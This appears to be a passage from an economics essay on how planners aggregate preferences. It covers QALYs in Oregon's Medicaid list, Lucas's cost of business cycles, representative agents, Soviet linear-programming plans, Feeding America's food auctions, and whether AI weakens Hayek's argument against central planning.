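Even with the more favourable ratings, saving the wheelchair user counts for less. The planner could avoid this by counting every life saved as 20 QALYs and still using 7.7 for preventing disability. But if she saved a wheelchair user's life and then cured the disability, she would record 27.7 QALYs for 20 years of life. She can't treat the two lives as equally worth saving and measure everything on one consistent scale unless she also says that preventing the disability is worth nothing.

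People who have lived with a condition are better placed to say what it is like, so their ratings seem the better evidence of how well a disabled person's life is going. But the fact that people cope well with disability doesn't necessarily mean society should spend less on preventing it. Someone may be content after an accident and still have lost abilities that she had good reason to keep. A hedonist would find this argument less convincing than an objective list theorist would.

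The same question arises for other groups. Women rated the symptoms of painful periods as less severe than men did, so the net benefit of treatment was lower when calculated from women's ratings (0.228) than from men's (0.261). Using only women's ratings would have put the treatment ten places lower on the list than using everyone's. People in poverty were more likely to give inconsistent answers, so excluding such answers would have disproportionately excluded the people Medicaid was meant to serve. However, poverty made no difference to the ratings themselves once the analysts had accounted for other characteristics.

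### What replaced the formula

Oregon began using a revised list in 1993. Tengs and colleagues say that the commission had ranked it mainly by improvement in five-year survival and by human judgement. In 2006 the commission designed another formula, which took effect in 2008. It gives each treatment a score of

category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need for treatment.

The total impact covers the loss of healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and, for some categories, the prevention of complications. Cost only breaks ties. The commission decided most of the important comparisons when it chose the categories, whose weights run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care of no consequence. A chronic disease programme has a weight of 75, so it scores 75 × 12 × 4 = 3,600 if it has an impact of 12 out of 25, an effectiveness of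 4 out of 5 and patients who always need it. A cure for a non-fatal condition has a weight of 20, so even with the highest possible marks for everything it scores only 20 × 30 × 5 = 3,000.

The list reduced spending less than its designers had hoped. DiPrete and Coffman report that the treatments Oregon paid for would cost about 90% as much as the entire list, because many expensive treatments rank near the top. The federal government was also reluctant to let the state cut more. In 2022 Oregon agreed with the federal government to phase out the list by January 2027.

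In England, NICE, the body that advises the health service on new treatments, still uses the cost per QALY, but it compares each treatment with a threshold instead of ranking them all in a single list. From 2009 to 2022 NICE accepted higher costs for drugs that prolonged the lives of dying patients, partly because of disputes like the one over Herceptin. In December 2025 the British government announced that the usual threshold would rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. NICE also planned to adopt new health-state values based on the general public's preferences, so the values still wouldn't come from patients' own ratings.

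### Asking people about results

A planner could also ask people what they want a health system to achieve as a whole, and let a computer choose the individual patients. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) does this for donated hearts. Participants chose between two overall results at a time, which differed in measures such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant, ease of transport and fairness. Each person answered about 40 questions.

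Zilberstein and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much weight each person put on each goal. To make the weights comparable between people, they scaled each person's weights to add up to 1, so that everyone had the same total weight. They then combined the weights into one utility function and used an optimisation program to search for the allocation policy that scored highest. The current American policy achieved 66% of the score possible for a planner who knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive, while the new policy achieved 95%.

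Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since nobody designed the present policy to maximise these weights. The new policy also did better on nearly every goal, which is more impressive because people with very different weights could agree that it was an improvement. Oregon's list lacked this advantage, since paying for tooth caps meant paying for fewer operations.

The utility function is linear, so each unit of a goal always adds the same amount to the score. Zilberstein and colleagues chose this form partly because they proved that learning about arbitrary preferences could take an impossibly large number of questions. They also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, and none predicted choices more accurately than the linear function. But a linear function has the property that people disliked in Oregon's formula. If ease of transport has any weight,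 a large enough improvement in it will outweigh an extra death on the waiting list.

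## Treating a whole economy as one person

Many models of national economies avoid having to combine people's preferences by using a representative agent, a single imaginary person whose choices stand for those of the whole population. In 1987 the economist Robert Lucas used one to calculate how much society would gain if booms and recessions disappeared. He put the gain at about 0.05% of consumption, and defended that figure in *Macroeconomic Priorities* (2003).

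### Lucas's calculation

The representative agent consumes the national average, which grows over time but fluctuates around its trend. Lucas asked what percentage increase in consumption would be as good for this person as removing the fluctuations. The person's utility from consuming c in a year is c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ln(c) when γ is 1. The person's risk aversion, γ, determines how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they consume more. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 4.

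Lucas assumed that the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed around its trend. The gain from removing the fluctuations is then approximately

½ × γ × σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. For American consumption per person from 1947 to 2001, σ was 0.032, so consumption was typically about 3.2% above or below its trend. With a risk aversion of 1, the gain is ½ × 0.032² = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

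A simpler case gives the same answer. Suppose someone consumes 103.2 in half of all years and 96.8 in the other half. With logarithmic utility, a steady √(103.2 × 96.8) = 99.95 would be just as good. So she would give up at most 0.05 from her average of 100 to avoid the swings, which is about $20 a year for someone who spends $40,000. As Barlevy (2005) explains, the figure is so low because total consumption isn't very volatile.

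Lucas compared this with an estimated gain of 1% of income from ending 10% inflation, and 2% to 4% of consumption from abolishing taxes on income from capital. He concluded that governments had little left to gain from smoothing out recessions, probably less than 0.1% of consumption. Raising γ to 4, the top of the range economists usually use, gives a gain of 0.2%. Explaining why shares have earned so much more than bonds seems to require a γ of 50 or 100, which would make the estimated gain far larger. Lucas replied that nobody has found such extreme caution in the insurance people buy or the extra pay they demand for jobs with unstable earnings.

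His figure covers only the fluctuations that remained under the policies of the time, so it leaves out the benefit those policies already provided. *The Welfare Costs of Business Cycles Unveiled* (Luduvice, 2021) puts the total cost of fluctuations at 11% of lifetime consumption, and the cost that remains under existing policies at 1.8%.

### Why economists wanted a person in the model

Until the 1970s, governments forecast the effects of policy mainly from statistical regularities, such as how much households had spent out of extra income. Lucas warned in 1976 that these regularities can change when policy changes. Suppose a government occasionally gives households a one-off £1,000, and a household spreads the money over its remaining 20 years by spending an extra £50 a year. A statistician would find that households spend 5p of each extra pound in the year they receive it. If the government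 then makes the payment every year, the household can spend the whole £1,000 each time, but a forecast based on the old regularity would be £50. The household's preferences are the same, but it now expects the payment every year.

This argument is called the Lucas critique. To predict the effect of a new policy, a planner needs a model of what the policy won't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. She can then work out what people with those preferences would do under the new policy. Economists therefore gave the people in their models utility functions instead of fixed spending habits.

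The critique is a reason to model preferences, but not to model only one person's. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) suggests that economists modelled a single person because they wanted each economy to have a single stable equilibrium, a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly what is for sale. An economy with one textbook consumer always has such an equilibrium.

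Treating the economy as one person also makes calculation easier. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, notes that economists usually predict what such an economy will do by solving for what a social planner would choose. This shortcut works when markets are efficient, because the economy then does what the planner would choose. In such an economy, recessions are the best response to bad luck with technology, and a policy that smoothed them out would make people worse off. Lucas didn't think this was true of actual recessions.

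### What the average leaves out

Averaging can cancel independent errors in a forecast, but it can also hide who bears a loss. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption and the total then falls by 1%. Everyone might consume 1% less, or one person in twenty might consume 20% less and the rest lose nothing. The representative agent consumes 1% less in both cases.

With a risk aversion of 4, a 1% fall for everyone reduces average utility by (0.99⁻³ − 1)/3 = 0.0102. A 20% fall for one person in 20 reduces it by (0.8⁻³ − 1)/3 ÷ 20 = 0.0159, which is 56% more. The table gives the loss relative to an equal fall for everyone.

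| Risk aversion | 1% less for everyone | 20% less for 1 in 20 | 50% less for 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 4.57 |

A planner who adds up these losses assumes that everyone has the same utility function. But the calculation also applies to one person who doesn't know whether she will be among the unlucky. She doesn't need to compare her utility with anyone else's to see that the concentrated recession is worse.

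Lucas reviewed two later models in which people can lose their jobs and own different amounts of wealth. In Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's model, the richest 5% of households own 54% of the wealth, close to the 51% they owned in the United States. Removing recessions is worth 0.1% of consumption on average, twice Lucas's figure, but 4% for unemployed people with little wealth. Some very rich households gain as much as 2%, perhaps because other people save less as a precaution and interest rates rise. Many households in the middle lose. Smith (2003), in *Tony Smith on Business Cycles and Inequality*, says that the question of who bears the cost is central to the public debate, and it can't be answered with an average.

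Kjetil Storesletten and colleagues obtained larger averages of 0.6% with a risk aversion of 2 and 2.5% with a risk aversion of 4, about 6 and 12 times what Lucas's formula gives. Their model assumes that a bad fall in earnings can lower a worker's pay for the rest of her working life, that such falls are more common in recessions, and that young workers can't borrow to get through them. According to the Economic Dynamics Newsletter, the team found support for the first two assumptions in data on individual earnings.

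The average estimates range from 0.1% to 2.5%, depending mostly on how long people's losses last and how much they dislike risk. Lucas accepted that earnings losses are persistent, but thought the results justified raising his estimate only about fivefold. He saw more promise in using these models to compare policies that prevent recessions with policies that spread their costs, such as unemployment insurance.

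### When many people can be treated as one

The representative agent can also mislead a planner who cares only about totals. Suppose Ann always spends 60% of her income on wine and Bob always spends 20%, and each has £100. Together they spend £80 of their £200 on wine, so an economist could describe them as one person who spends 40%. A tax then moves £50 from Ann to Bob. Each now spends £30 on wine, so the representative agent's preferences appear to have changed, with only 30% of income going to wine.

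Neither Ann's nor Bob's tastes have changed, but the representative agent's preferences were another regularity that depended on policy, so the Lucas critique applies to them too. Kirman cites a study of limits on how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The limits constrain only some investors, so an economist who modelled a representative investor before the limits changed would misjudge the effect of the change.

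In 1953 the economist Terence Gorman worked out when redistribution leaves total demand unchanged. At any given prices, each person's purchases of a good must follow

purchases = aᵢ + b × income,

where aᵢ can differ between people but b must be the same for everyone. The total is then the sum of the aᵢ plus b times total income, however people share that income. If an extra pound leads a poor family to spend 40p more on food, it must do the same for a billionaire. This is hard to believe. Some other conditions also work, such as everyone keeping a fixed share of total income and always buying goods in the same proportions as their income grows. But fixed shares rule out most of the policies that a planner would want to study.

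Attitudes to risk are no easier to combine. Jackson and Yariv show in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a population with the kind of utility function Lucas used generally has no representative with a function of the same kind. Suppose Ann's risk aversion, γ, is 1, Bob's is 4, and both always consume the same amount. If we add their utilities, the combined person has a risk aversion of 2.5 when each consumes one unit but 1.3 when each consumes two, so no single value of γ describes that person.

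### Rational people and disorderly totals

Without these conditions, the total demand of rational people need not look even roughly like that of one rational person, as Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s. Apart from technicalities, total demand is guaranteed to have only three properties: it doesn't jump when prices change slightly, people can't plan to spend more in total than the value of what they own, and only relative prices matter. Any pattern of demand with these properties could come from an economy of rational people.

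Such an economy may have several equilibria, and the group may choose x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. This result shows that rational households can produce disorderly demand, although Becker showed that demand can be orderly even when households choose at random. One reason is that a price change also redistributes income. When wine becomes more expensive, vineyard owners get richer, and if they like wine, total demand for it may rise. But Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that demand can be disorderly even when everyone has the same preferences and nearly the same income.

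### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman argues that a representative agent can prefer the situation before a policy when every real person prefers the one after it, or the reverse, even if the agent's purchases match the economy's totals in both. A planner who relied on the agent's preference could therefore misjudge the policy.

Suppose Ann and Bob each rank combinations of bread and wine by the number of loaves times the number of bottles, so each spends half their income on bread and half on wine.

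| | Price of bread | Price of wine | Income each | Each person buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £1.00 | £1 | £20 | 10 loaves, 10 bottles |
| After | £0.30 | £1 | £12 | 20 loaves, 6 bottles |

Ann and Bob both prefer the situation after the policy, because their scores rise from 100 to 120. Suppose a representative agent has their combined income and values each of the first 20 loaves as much as two bottles of wine, each of the next 20 as much as a third of a bottle, and any more at nothing. This agent buys 20 loaves and 20 bottles before the policy, and 40 loaves and 12 bottles after it, exactly matching Ann and Bob's totals. Measured in bottles, the first bundle is worth 20 + 40 = 60 to the agent and the second only 12 + 40 + 6.7 = 58.7, so the agent prefers the situation before the policy, which both Ann and Bob reject.

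An economist could rule out this particular representative by observing what people buy at other prices. However, Michael Jerison found examples in which the conflict remains even when the representative matches total demand at every price. In one, from *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (2006), the price of a good doubles, and the real consumers need 56% more income than the representative does to make up for it. The match with the earlier 56% is a coincidence. Everyone in this example has the same income, so inequality doesn't explain the conflict.

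Jerison also showed that conflicts this large can occur only if the representative buys more of some good when its price rises, which is rare. He thinks the conflicts are probably small in most models of national economies. *Discrete Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory* reports that for a broad class of models, in which people with different tastes and incomes choose between products, the representative is always a legitimate guide to total welfare. A planner still has to look at the individuals to know who gains and who loses.

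### Order from differences

Differences between people can also make total demand more orderly. When potatoes become more expensive, people switch to other foods, which reduces demand for potatoes. But the price rise also makes potato buyers poorer, and poorer people sometimes buy more potatoes. Total demand rises only if the second effect is larger than the first.

In 1983 the economist Werner Hildenbrand showed that total demand for each good falls as its price rises, even if some individuals' demand doesn't, provided that tastes are equally varied at every income and each higher income band contains fewer people than the one below. People with no income buy no potatoes, for example, so purchases of potatoes have to rise with income before they can fall. The rise happens at lower incomes, where there are more people, so it outweighs the fall.

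Real income distributions don't have quite this shape, since few people have almost no income. Kirman considers the original assumption unacceptable but says Hildenbrand later gave an argument for expecting the same result in practice. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that sufficiently varied preferences can also make demand orderly, even if people aren't rational beyond staying within their budgets. These results make total demand easier to predict, but as with Becker's random households, that demand may still not reflect anyone's preferences.

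### Forecasting everyone's wealth

Economists now routinely use models with many households. In these models, people earn different amounts, lose jobs at different times and accumulate different amounts of wealth. A planner can use the models to see how a recession affects each group, but she still has to decide how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

Moll argues that these models make an implausible assumption about how people predict the future. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts use the true probabilities in the model. A household choosing how much to save cares about future wages and interest rates. Those depend on how much everyone else will save, which depends on how much wealth everyone has.

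Suppose rich households keep 90% of their wealth for next year and poor ones keep 50%. Two economies each have a total wealth of 1,000 and the same interest rate today. If the rich own 800 of it, 820 will be left next year. If they own only 400, 660 will be left, and scarcer capital will probably mean a higher interest rate. Today's interest rate and total wealth aren't enough to predict next year's rate, so a household with rational expectations also has to know how wealth is distributed.

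A computer might describe the distribution of income and wealth with 100,000 numbers, and each household's plan has to allow for every way those numbers could change. Mathematicians have nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation". Moll points out that it is hard to solve even with economists' best computers, yet the models assume that households have solved it when they consider a mortgage. Krusell and Smith simplified the problem by letting households forecast averages, such as mean wealth, but Moll doubts that people do this either.

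He proposes that the people in these models forecast prices directly. Their forecasts should be easy to compute, agree with evidence about real people's expectations, and change when policy changes. The last requirement comes from the Lucas critique. An economist can ask people what interest rate they expect and use the answers in a model, but a new policy might change those answers. One solution is to describe the policy in a survey and ask what people would expect under it, though each policy requires a new survey.

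Another approach is to model how people learn. In the simplest case, they expect next year's price to be the average of all past prices. If the price averaged £10 over four years and is £15 in the fifth, their forecast rises by a fifth of the £5 surprise, to £11. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, develop a mathematical version of this approach and show that when households use their own beliefs about prices, they can plan without tracking the whole distribution of wealth.

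*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trying them repeatedly in a simulation. The model's households know their own finances but learn how prices behave from simulated histories, and they base their decisions on current prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in the method's immediate predecessor, decisions still depended on the whole distribution of wealth.

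Yang and colleagues used the new method to solve a version of Krusell and Smith's model in 55 seconds, and the results closely matched those with rational expectations. Letting households use past prices as well made little difference. They also solved, in about 75 seconds, a model that every team in an earlier comparison project had failed to solve. They haven't yet applied the method to financial crises, where ignoring the distribution of wealth might matter more.

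Yang and colleagues don't claim that people learn this way. Their simulated households also all learn from the same economy, while surveys find that real people disagree widely about where prices are heading. Moll suggests adding a distribution of beliefs to the distribution of wealth that these models already track.

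## Soviet plans to compute the economy

Some Soviet mathematicians and economists hoped to compute the best plan for a real country, rather than for a model economy whose households, factories and goal an economist had invented. Their method began in 1938, when the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was advising the Plywood Trust on how to distribute raw materials to get the most output. As Econlib explains, he saw that this meant maximising a linear function subject to many constraints. A linear function is a weighted sum, such as three times the number of towels plus the number of sheets. Mathematicians now call the method linear programming.

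### Towels and sheets

Suppose a factory has 100 hours of labour and 100 kg of cotton. A towel takes 1 hour and 2 kg, and a sheet takes 2 hours and 1 kg. If the factory makes T towels and S sheets, its limits are

T + 2S ≤ 100 for labour, and 2T + S ≤ 100 for cotton.

The planner gives each good a weight and looks for the plan with the highest weighted total. The total and the limits are linear, so she only has to compare the plans at the corners, where the factory makes as much as it can of one good or uses up both resources.

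| Plan | Total with equal weights | Total if a towel counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50 towels, no sheets | 50 | 150 |
| No towels, 50 sheets | 50 | 50 |
| 33⅓ of each | 66.7 | 133.3 |

If towels and sheets have equal weight, the factory should make 33 of each. If a towel counts three times as much as a sheet, it should make 50 towels and no sheets, and leave 50 hours of labour unused. The best plan changes from the first to the second when a towel becomes worth more than two sheets. The planner therefore doesn't need exact weights, but she does need to know whether a towel is worth more or less than two sheets, and she can't work that out from the figures for labour and cotton.

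The method also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the best total would rise with one more unit of it. With equal weights, an extra hour would let the factory make 33 towels and 34 sheets. The total would rise from 66⅔ to 67, so an hour's shadow price is a third of a point. If towels count three times as much as sheets, the shadow price is zero, because the factory already has hours to spare. Shadow prices depend on the weights, so the planner can't use them to choose the weights.

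### From one factory to a country

Kantorovich's *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939) applied the method to building materials, farmland and freight. In his Nobel autobiography, he recalled being most attracted to extending it to an industry, a region and the whole national economy.

Soviet officials were meanwhile planning by hand. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) describes the results, drawing on a 1973 book about Soviet planning and on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's historical novel. Administrators often tracked only the 10,000 most important of several hundred thousand commodities, so factories stood idle for months waiting for parts that nobody had planned. They measured steel tubes by weight, in a few broad classes. Making thick tubes was the easiest way to meet the targets, so thin ones were always scarce. When administrators raised the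 target for one product, they usually raised the targets for its suppliers but not for the suppliers' suppliers.

In the 1960s a group known as the optimal planners argued for linear programming instead. They had some success in the steel industry, where about 60,000 customers ordered 10,000 products from 500 producers. But politicians kept inefficient cement factories open after calculations had shown that they should close. The planners could work only in narrow parts of the economy, and they had to use commodity values that older administrators had set without any clear principle.

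They wanted to go much further and plan the whole economy through prices. Planners would calculate the shadow prices, set actual prices to match them, and let factories buy and sell as they liked. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov had a rival proposal for a national computer network. *Red Plenty* describes it as a scheme for a machine that would run the physical economy directly, without money.

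Prices alone may not lead a factory to the optimal plan. With equal weights, an hour of labour and a kilogram of cotton both have a shadow price of a third, so a towel and a sheet each cost 1 to make and are each worth 1. A factory that knew only these prices would have no reason to make 33 of each rather than 50 towels. The Soviet government never adopted the optimal planners' larger ideas, so the case against them is mostly theoretical.

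### Who sets the weights

Kantorovich avoided choosing weights by assuming a "given assortment", a fixed ratio in which the economy should produce its goods. The planner then aims for as many complete sets as possible. The factory makes 33 of each good if a set has one towel and one sheet, or about 43 towels and 14 sheets if a set has three towels and one sheet. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that somebody still has to choose the ratio.

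A firm can compare towels and sheets by how much money each would bring in. The planners of an entire economy can't use profit to compare goods, because they set the prices that determine it. Money is also a claim on goods that other people produce, so it makes no sense for an economy to maximise its claims on itself. Alec Nove, an economist who studied the Soviet Union, called the values contained in any choice of goal "planners' preferences".

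Nove reported that the Soviet Union had about 12 million different products in 1983, counting particular ball-bearings and sizes of brown shoe separately. An official who spent one minute setting each product's weight, working eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need 100 years. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, subject to the difficulties Arrow proved for any voting rule. Officials would still have to fill in the details, as they would under a dictator, and Shalizi argues that those details depend on values as much as the summaries do.

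Even a plan that everyone had agreed on would contain mistakes about what people wanted. In a market, shoppers correct such mistakes by leaving things on the shelf, and Shalizi thinks nobody has proposed other feedback as rich and easy to use.

However, markets also weight people's wants by how much money each person has, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's hunger. The optimal planners hoped to correct this by distributing goods more equally and favouring books over alcohol. Shalizi would rather keep markets and give people roughly similar amounts to spend.

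### What factory managers know

Economists had been arguing since 1920 about whether planning could work, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises began it by claiming that a socialist state couldn't use its resources efficiently. He argued that without private owners, there would be no market for factories and machines, and so no prices to show what they were worth.

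In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. In the version Shalizi describes in *Planned Economies* (2021), the board proposes prices and asks firms what they would buy and produce. If factories ask for 120 kg of cotton when only 100 kg is available, the board raises the price and asks again.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the facts a planner needs "are never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". One person knows that a lorry is about to travel half empty, and another knows of spare stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. People can't put some of this knowledge into words, and some of it is useful for only a few hours.

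Lange's scheme meets part of this objection, because a manager can use everything she knows to decide what to order without having to explain it. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, Lange added that computers could now do the trial and error faster than markets. But the board would have to update millions of prices as conditions changed, and managers would have to answer honestly.

Soviet managers had good reasons not to report their true needs. Suppose the manager of the towel workshop claims that a towel takes 2.5 kg of cotton when it really takes 2 kg. With equal weights, the best plan on the false figures is 25 towels and 37.5 sheets. The workshop receives 62.5 kg of cotton but needs only 50 kg, so it can meet its target easily and keep 12.5 kg in reserve. Society gets about eight fewer towels than under the plan based on the true figures, and only about four more sheets.

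A planner can allow for random errors in her data, at least on average, but Shalizi knows of no good mathematical way to deal with lying. According to Said, Soviet managers routinely misreported what their factories could do to get more resources. A planner could try to design rewards that encourage honesty, but these have drawbacks too, as the theory of the optimal income tax shows.

### A thousand years for one plan

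Even with honest data, the planner has to solve the problem. The best methods that Shalizi considered can guarantee a solution in a number of arithmetical steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m grows in line with n, the number of steps grows as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times as large therefore takes 1,000^3.5 times as long, or about 30 billion times.

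In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with about 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed that it would take one second. But a plan for 12 million products must also distinguish where each one is, because a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk. With a thousand locations, the problem has 12 billion variables and would take about 30 billion seconds to solve, or roughly a thousand years. No known method would calculate the shadow prices alone any faster.

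Accepting an error of 1% instead of 0.01% would only halve the computing time. Dividing the economy into a thousand separate problems would reduce it to about 17 minutes, but the problems aren't separate, because they all compete for the same workers. Shalizi remarks that a set of computers that each planned one part of the economy and ignored the rest would behave very much like firms.

Fixed costs make the planner's problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a plane however few people are on it, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. A planner deciding which of 40 factories to open has more than a trillion combinations to consider. Good software can quickly rule out most of them in many cases, but not all.

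Shalizi's 2012 estimate already allowed for about a decade of faster computers, because he assumed that a problem that then took a few minutes would take one second. If speeds had doubled every 18 months, as he supposed, they would have risen about 650-fold by 2026. The same problem would now take less than a second, and his estimate would fall from a thousand years to a few centuries.

The better reason for optimism is that his formula guarantees a limit on the computation needed for even the hardest problems of a given size. Most products use only a few others directly, so a real economy has far fewer connections than the formula allows for. Some newer software exploits this by running many simple steps on graphics processors. The computation needed for each step depends on the number of connections, although the number of steps can still be very large. It is not yet known whether such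 methods could plan a whole country's economy in detail.

### Planning without finding the optimum

In *Towards a New Socialism*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell defend planning partly by giving the planners an easier calculation. The planners work out how many hours of labour go into each product, including the labour in its materials. They can start with a rough guess and improve it in rounds. If each of 12 million products has 100 direct inputs, a round takes 1.2 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Adding a thousand locations makes each round about a thousand times as long, rather than 30 billion times as long.

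Shops then charge the price that will just sell their stock, and people pay with tokens earned by working. If a towel contains two hours of labour and sells for three hours' worth of tokens, the planners make more towels. For consumer goods, this largely avoids the problem of planners' preferences, because shoppers supply the weights. It doesn't settle how much of the economy should go to hospitals or defence.

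Shalizi doubts that Cockshott appreciates how hard planning is, though he admits he is judging the papers and not the book. Said also withdrew an earlier suggestion that the full problem is manageable because products have few connections between them. The objection seems right about finding the optimum, because adding up labour is a different task from choosing the best plan. When a towel counts for three sheets, the factory has 50 idle hours and is short only of cotton, so a planner who tried to save labour would save the wrong thing. But an economy doesn't have to be optimal to be worth having, and nobody claims that real markets find the optimum either.

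### Food banks that bid

Feeding America, an American charity, had a smaller version of the planners' problem. It distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks, which pass it on to local pantries and soup kitchens. Until 2005 it used a formula to rank food banks by how many poor people lived in their area and how much food they had already received, and offered each truckload to the one at the front of the queue. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, found that the formula worked as intended, since an area with 1% more need received 1.01% more food.

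But the food banks got about three quarters of their food from other donors, and headquarters knew little about those donations. Headquarters once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank that refused a load still lost its place in the queue.

Prendergast, an economist, helped to design a replacement in which food banks bid against one another using an artificial currency called shares. Headquarters gives more shares to areas with more need. Food banks submit secret bids twice a day, and each truckload goes to the highest bidder. At midnight, headquarters redistributes the shares spent that day, again according to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. A food bank can also bid a negative amount, to receive shares for taking something nobody wants.

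John Arnold, a food bank director on the design committee, objected at first: "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the system's keenest users. The auctions were still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

The bids revealed things that headquarters hadn't known. A food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal, mainly because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Food banks with few local donors bought large amounts of cheap food, while those with many donors bought less of everything. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimated that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million a year in transport. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client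 than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds, although other things may have contributed.

Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate the old queue. He estimated that the auctions were as good for food banks as having 32.7% more food, and that about 88% of food banks were better off. Only 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how strongly they wanted each load, while 48% came from offering many loads at once, which let them see what else was available before deciding. A charity could offer food in batches without holding auctions, though it would still have to let food banks choose.

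Feeding America's headquarters, rather than the market, still decides how many shares each food bank gets, which means judging how much one area's needs count against another's. The food banks decide only how to use their shares. Feeding America also has an easier task than the Soviet planners had, because it distributes existing food and doesn't have to decide what anyone should produce.

### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

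Hayek wrote that nobody could ever collect the knowledge a planner needs. Pałka (2020) replies in *Algorithmic Central Planning* that this depends on the technology available. He argues that if planning became more efficient than markets, people would have to choose between efficiency and freedom, and many might give up some freedom for convenience without consciously deciding to.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, develop the economic side of this argument. They expect AI to turn local and unspoken knowledge into data that people can copy and send to a headquarters, and to let the headquarters process far more of it. In their model, a firm has N similar branches and its headquarters can handle K of them. Central ownership is better whenever

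λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a branch manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get without the headquarters. Suppose there are 100 branches and α is 0.2. If the headquarters can handle 50 branches, centralising is sure to be better when λ is above 2.4. If AI lets it handle all 100, that threshold falls to 1.2.

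Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to firms that have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters uses detailed sales data to decide what each shop will stock.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, answers that AI can also give local businesses knowledge that was held centrally. A restaurant chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply chains, but an independent restaurant with a good AI system might no longer need its help. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. His doubt seems to raise a serious problem for anyone extending the argument to a whole country. Mrs. Fields aimed to make money from cookies, but a national planner with the same computers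 would still have to decide how many towels a sheet is worth.

The dispute is also about two kinds of knowledge, physical facts and preferences. A lorry is half empty whether or not anyone records it, so a planner can learn this from a sensor. Preferences are harder to collect, because people often work out what they want only when they have to choose. The director of a food bank may not consider how much produce she would give up for a pound of cereal until she has a limited number of shares to spend. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may never learn preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones, but they expect such exceptions to matter less over time.

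Altmann's results suggest that some of what looks like preference is information that a planner could collect. He estimated that changes in food banks' stocks account for 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in their bids. With a sensor in every warehouse, headquarters might have predicted much of what the food banks wanted. However, Altmann couldn't see the stocks and had to infer them, partly by assuming that they explained why a food bank's bidding changed over time. He also used the bids to learn how stocks affect demand, and those bids existed only because food banks had been choosing for years.

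Walmart's data similarly record what customers did with their own money when they could have shopped elsewhere. A planner who replaced shops with deliveries chosen by a computer would stop producing such records, and her predictions would get worse as tastes changed. She could still predict demand for some new things. McFadden forecast the use of a railway that nobody had ridden by treating it as a combination of travel time and cost, but this method is harder to apply to a product unlike anything people have bought before.

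People could also lose knowledge if they made fewer decisions. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which sufficiently accurate AI advice can lead people to learn so little for themselves that the general knowledge they share eventually disappears. People in the model are best off when the advice is less accurate than it could be.

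## The optimal income tax when ability is hidden

A planner who wants to redistribute income faces the problem that people who could earn a lot can choose to earn little. Soviet planners had a similar problem with managers who misreported what their factories could do, and they never found a good way to deal with it. In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971), the economist James Mirrlees showed how to calculate the best policy for a planner who knows how many people there are at each level of ability but sees only what each individual earns.

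### Why the planner can't equalise incomes

Suppose Ann would produce £200 if she worked all day, and Bob would produce £100. Both have a utility function that Mirrlees used in one of his examples, the logarithm of their spending plus the logarithm of the share of the day they have free. Multiplying spending by free time gives a score that ranks each person's options in the same order as this function does.

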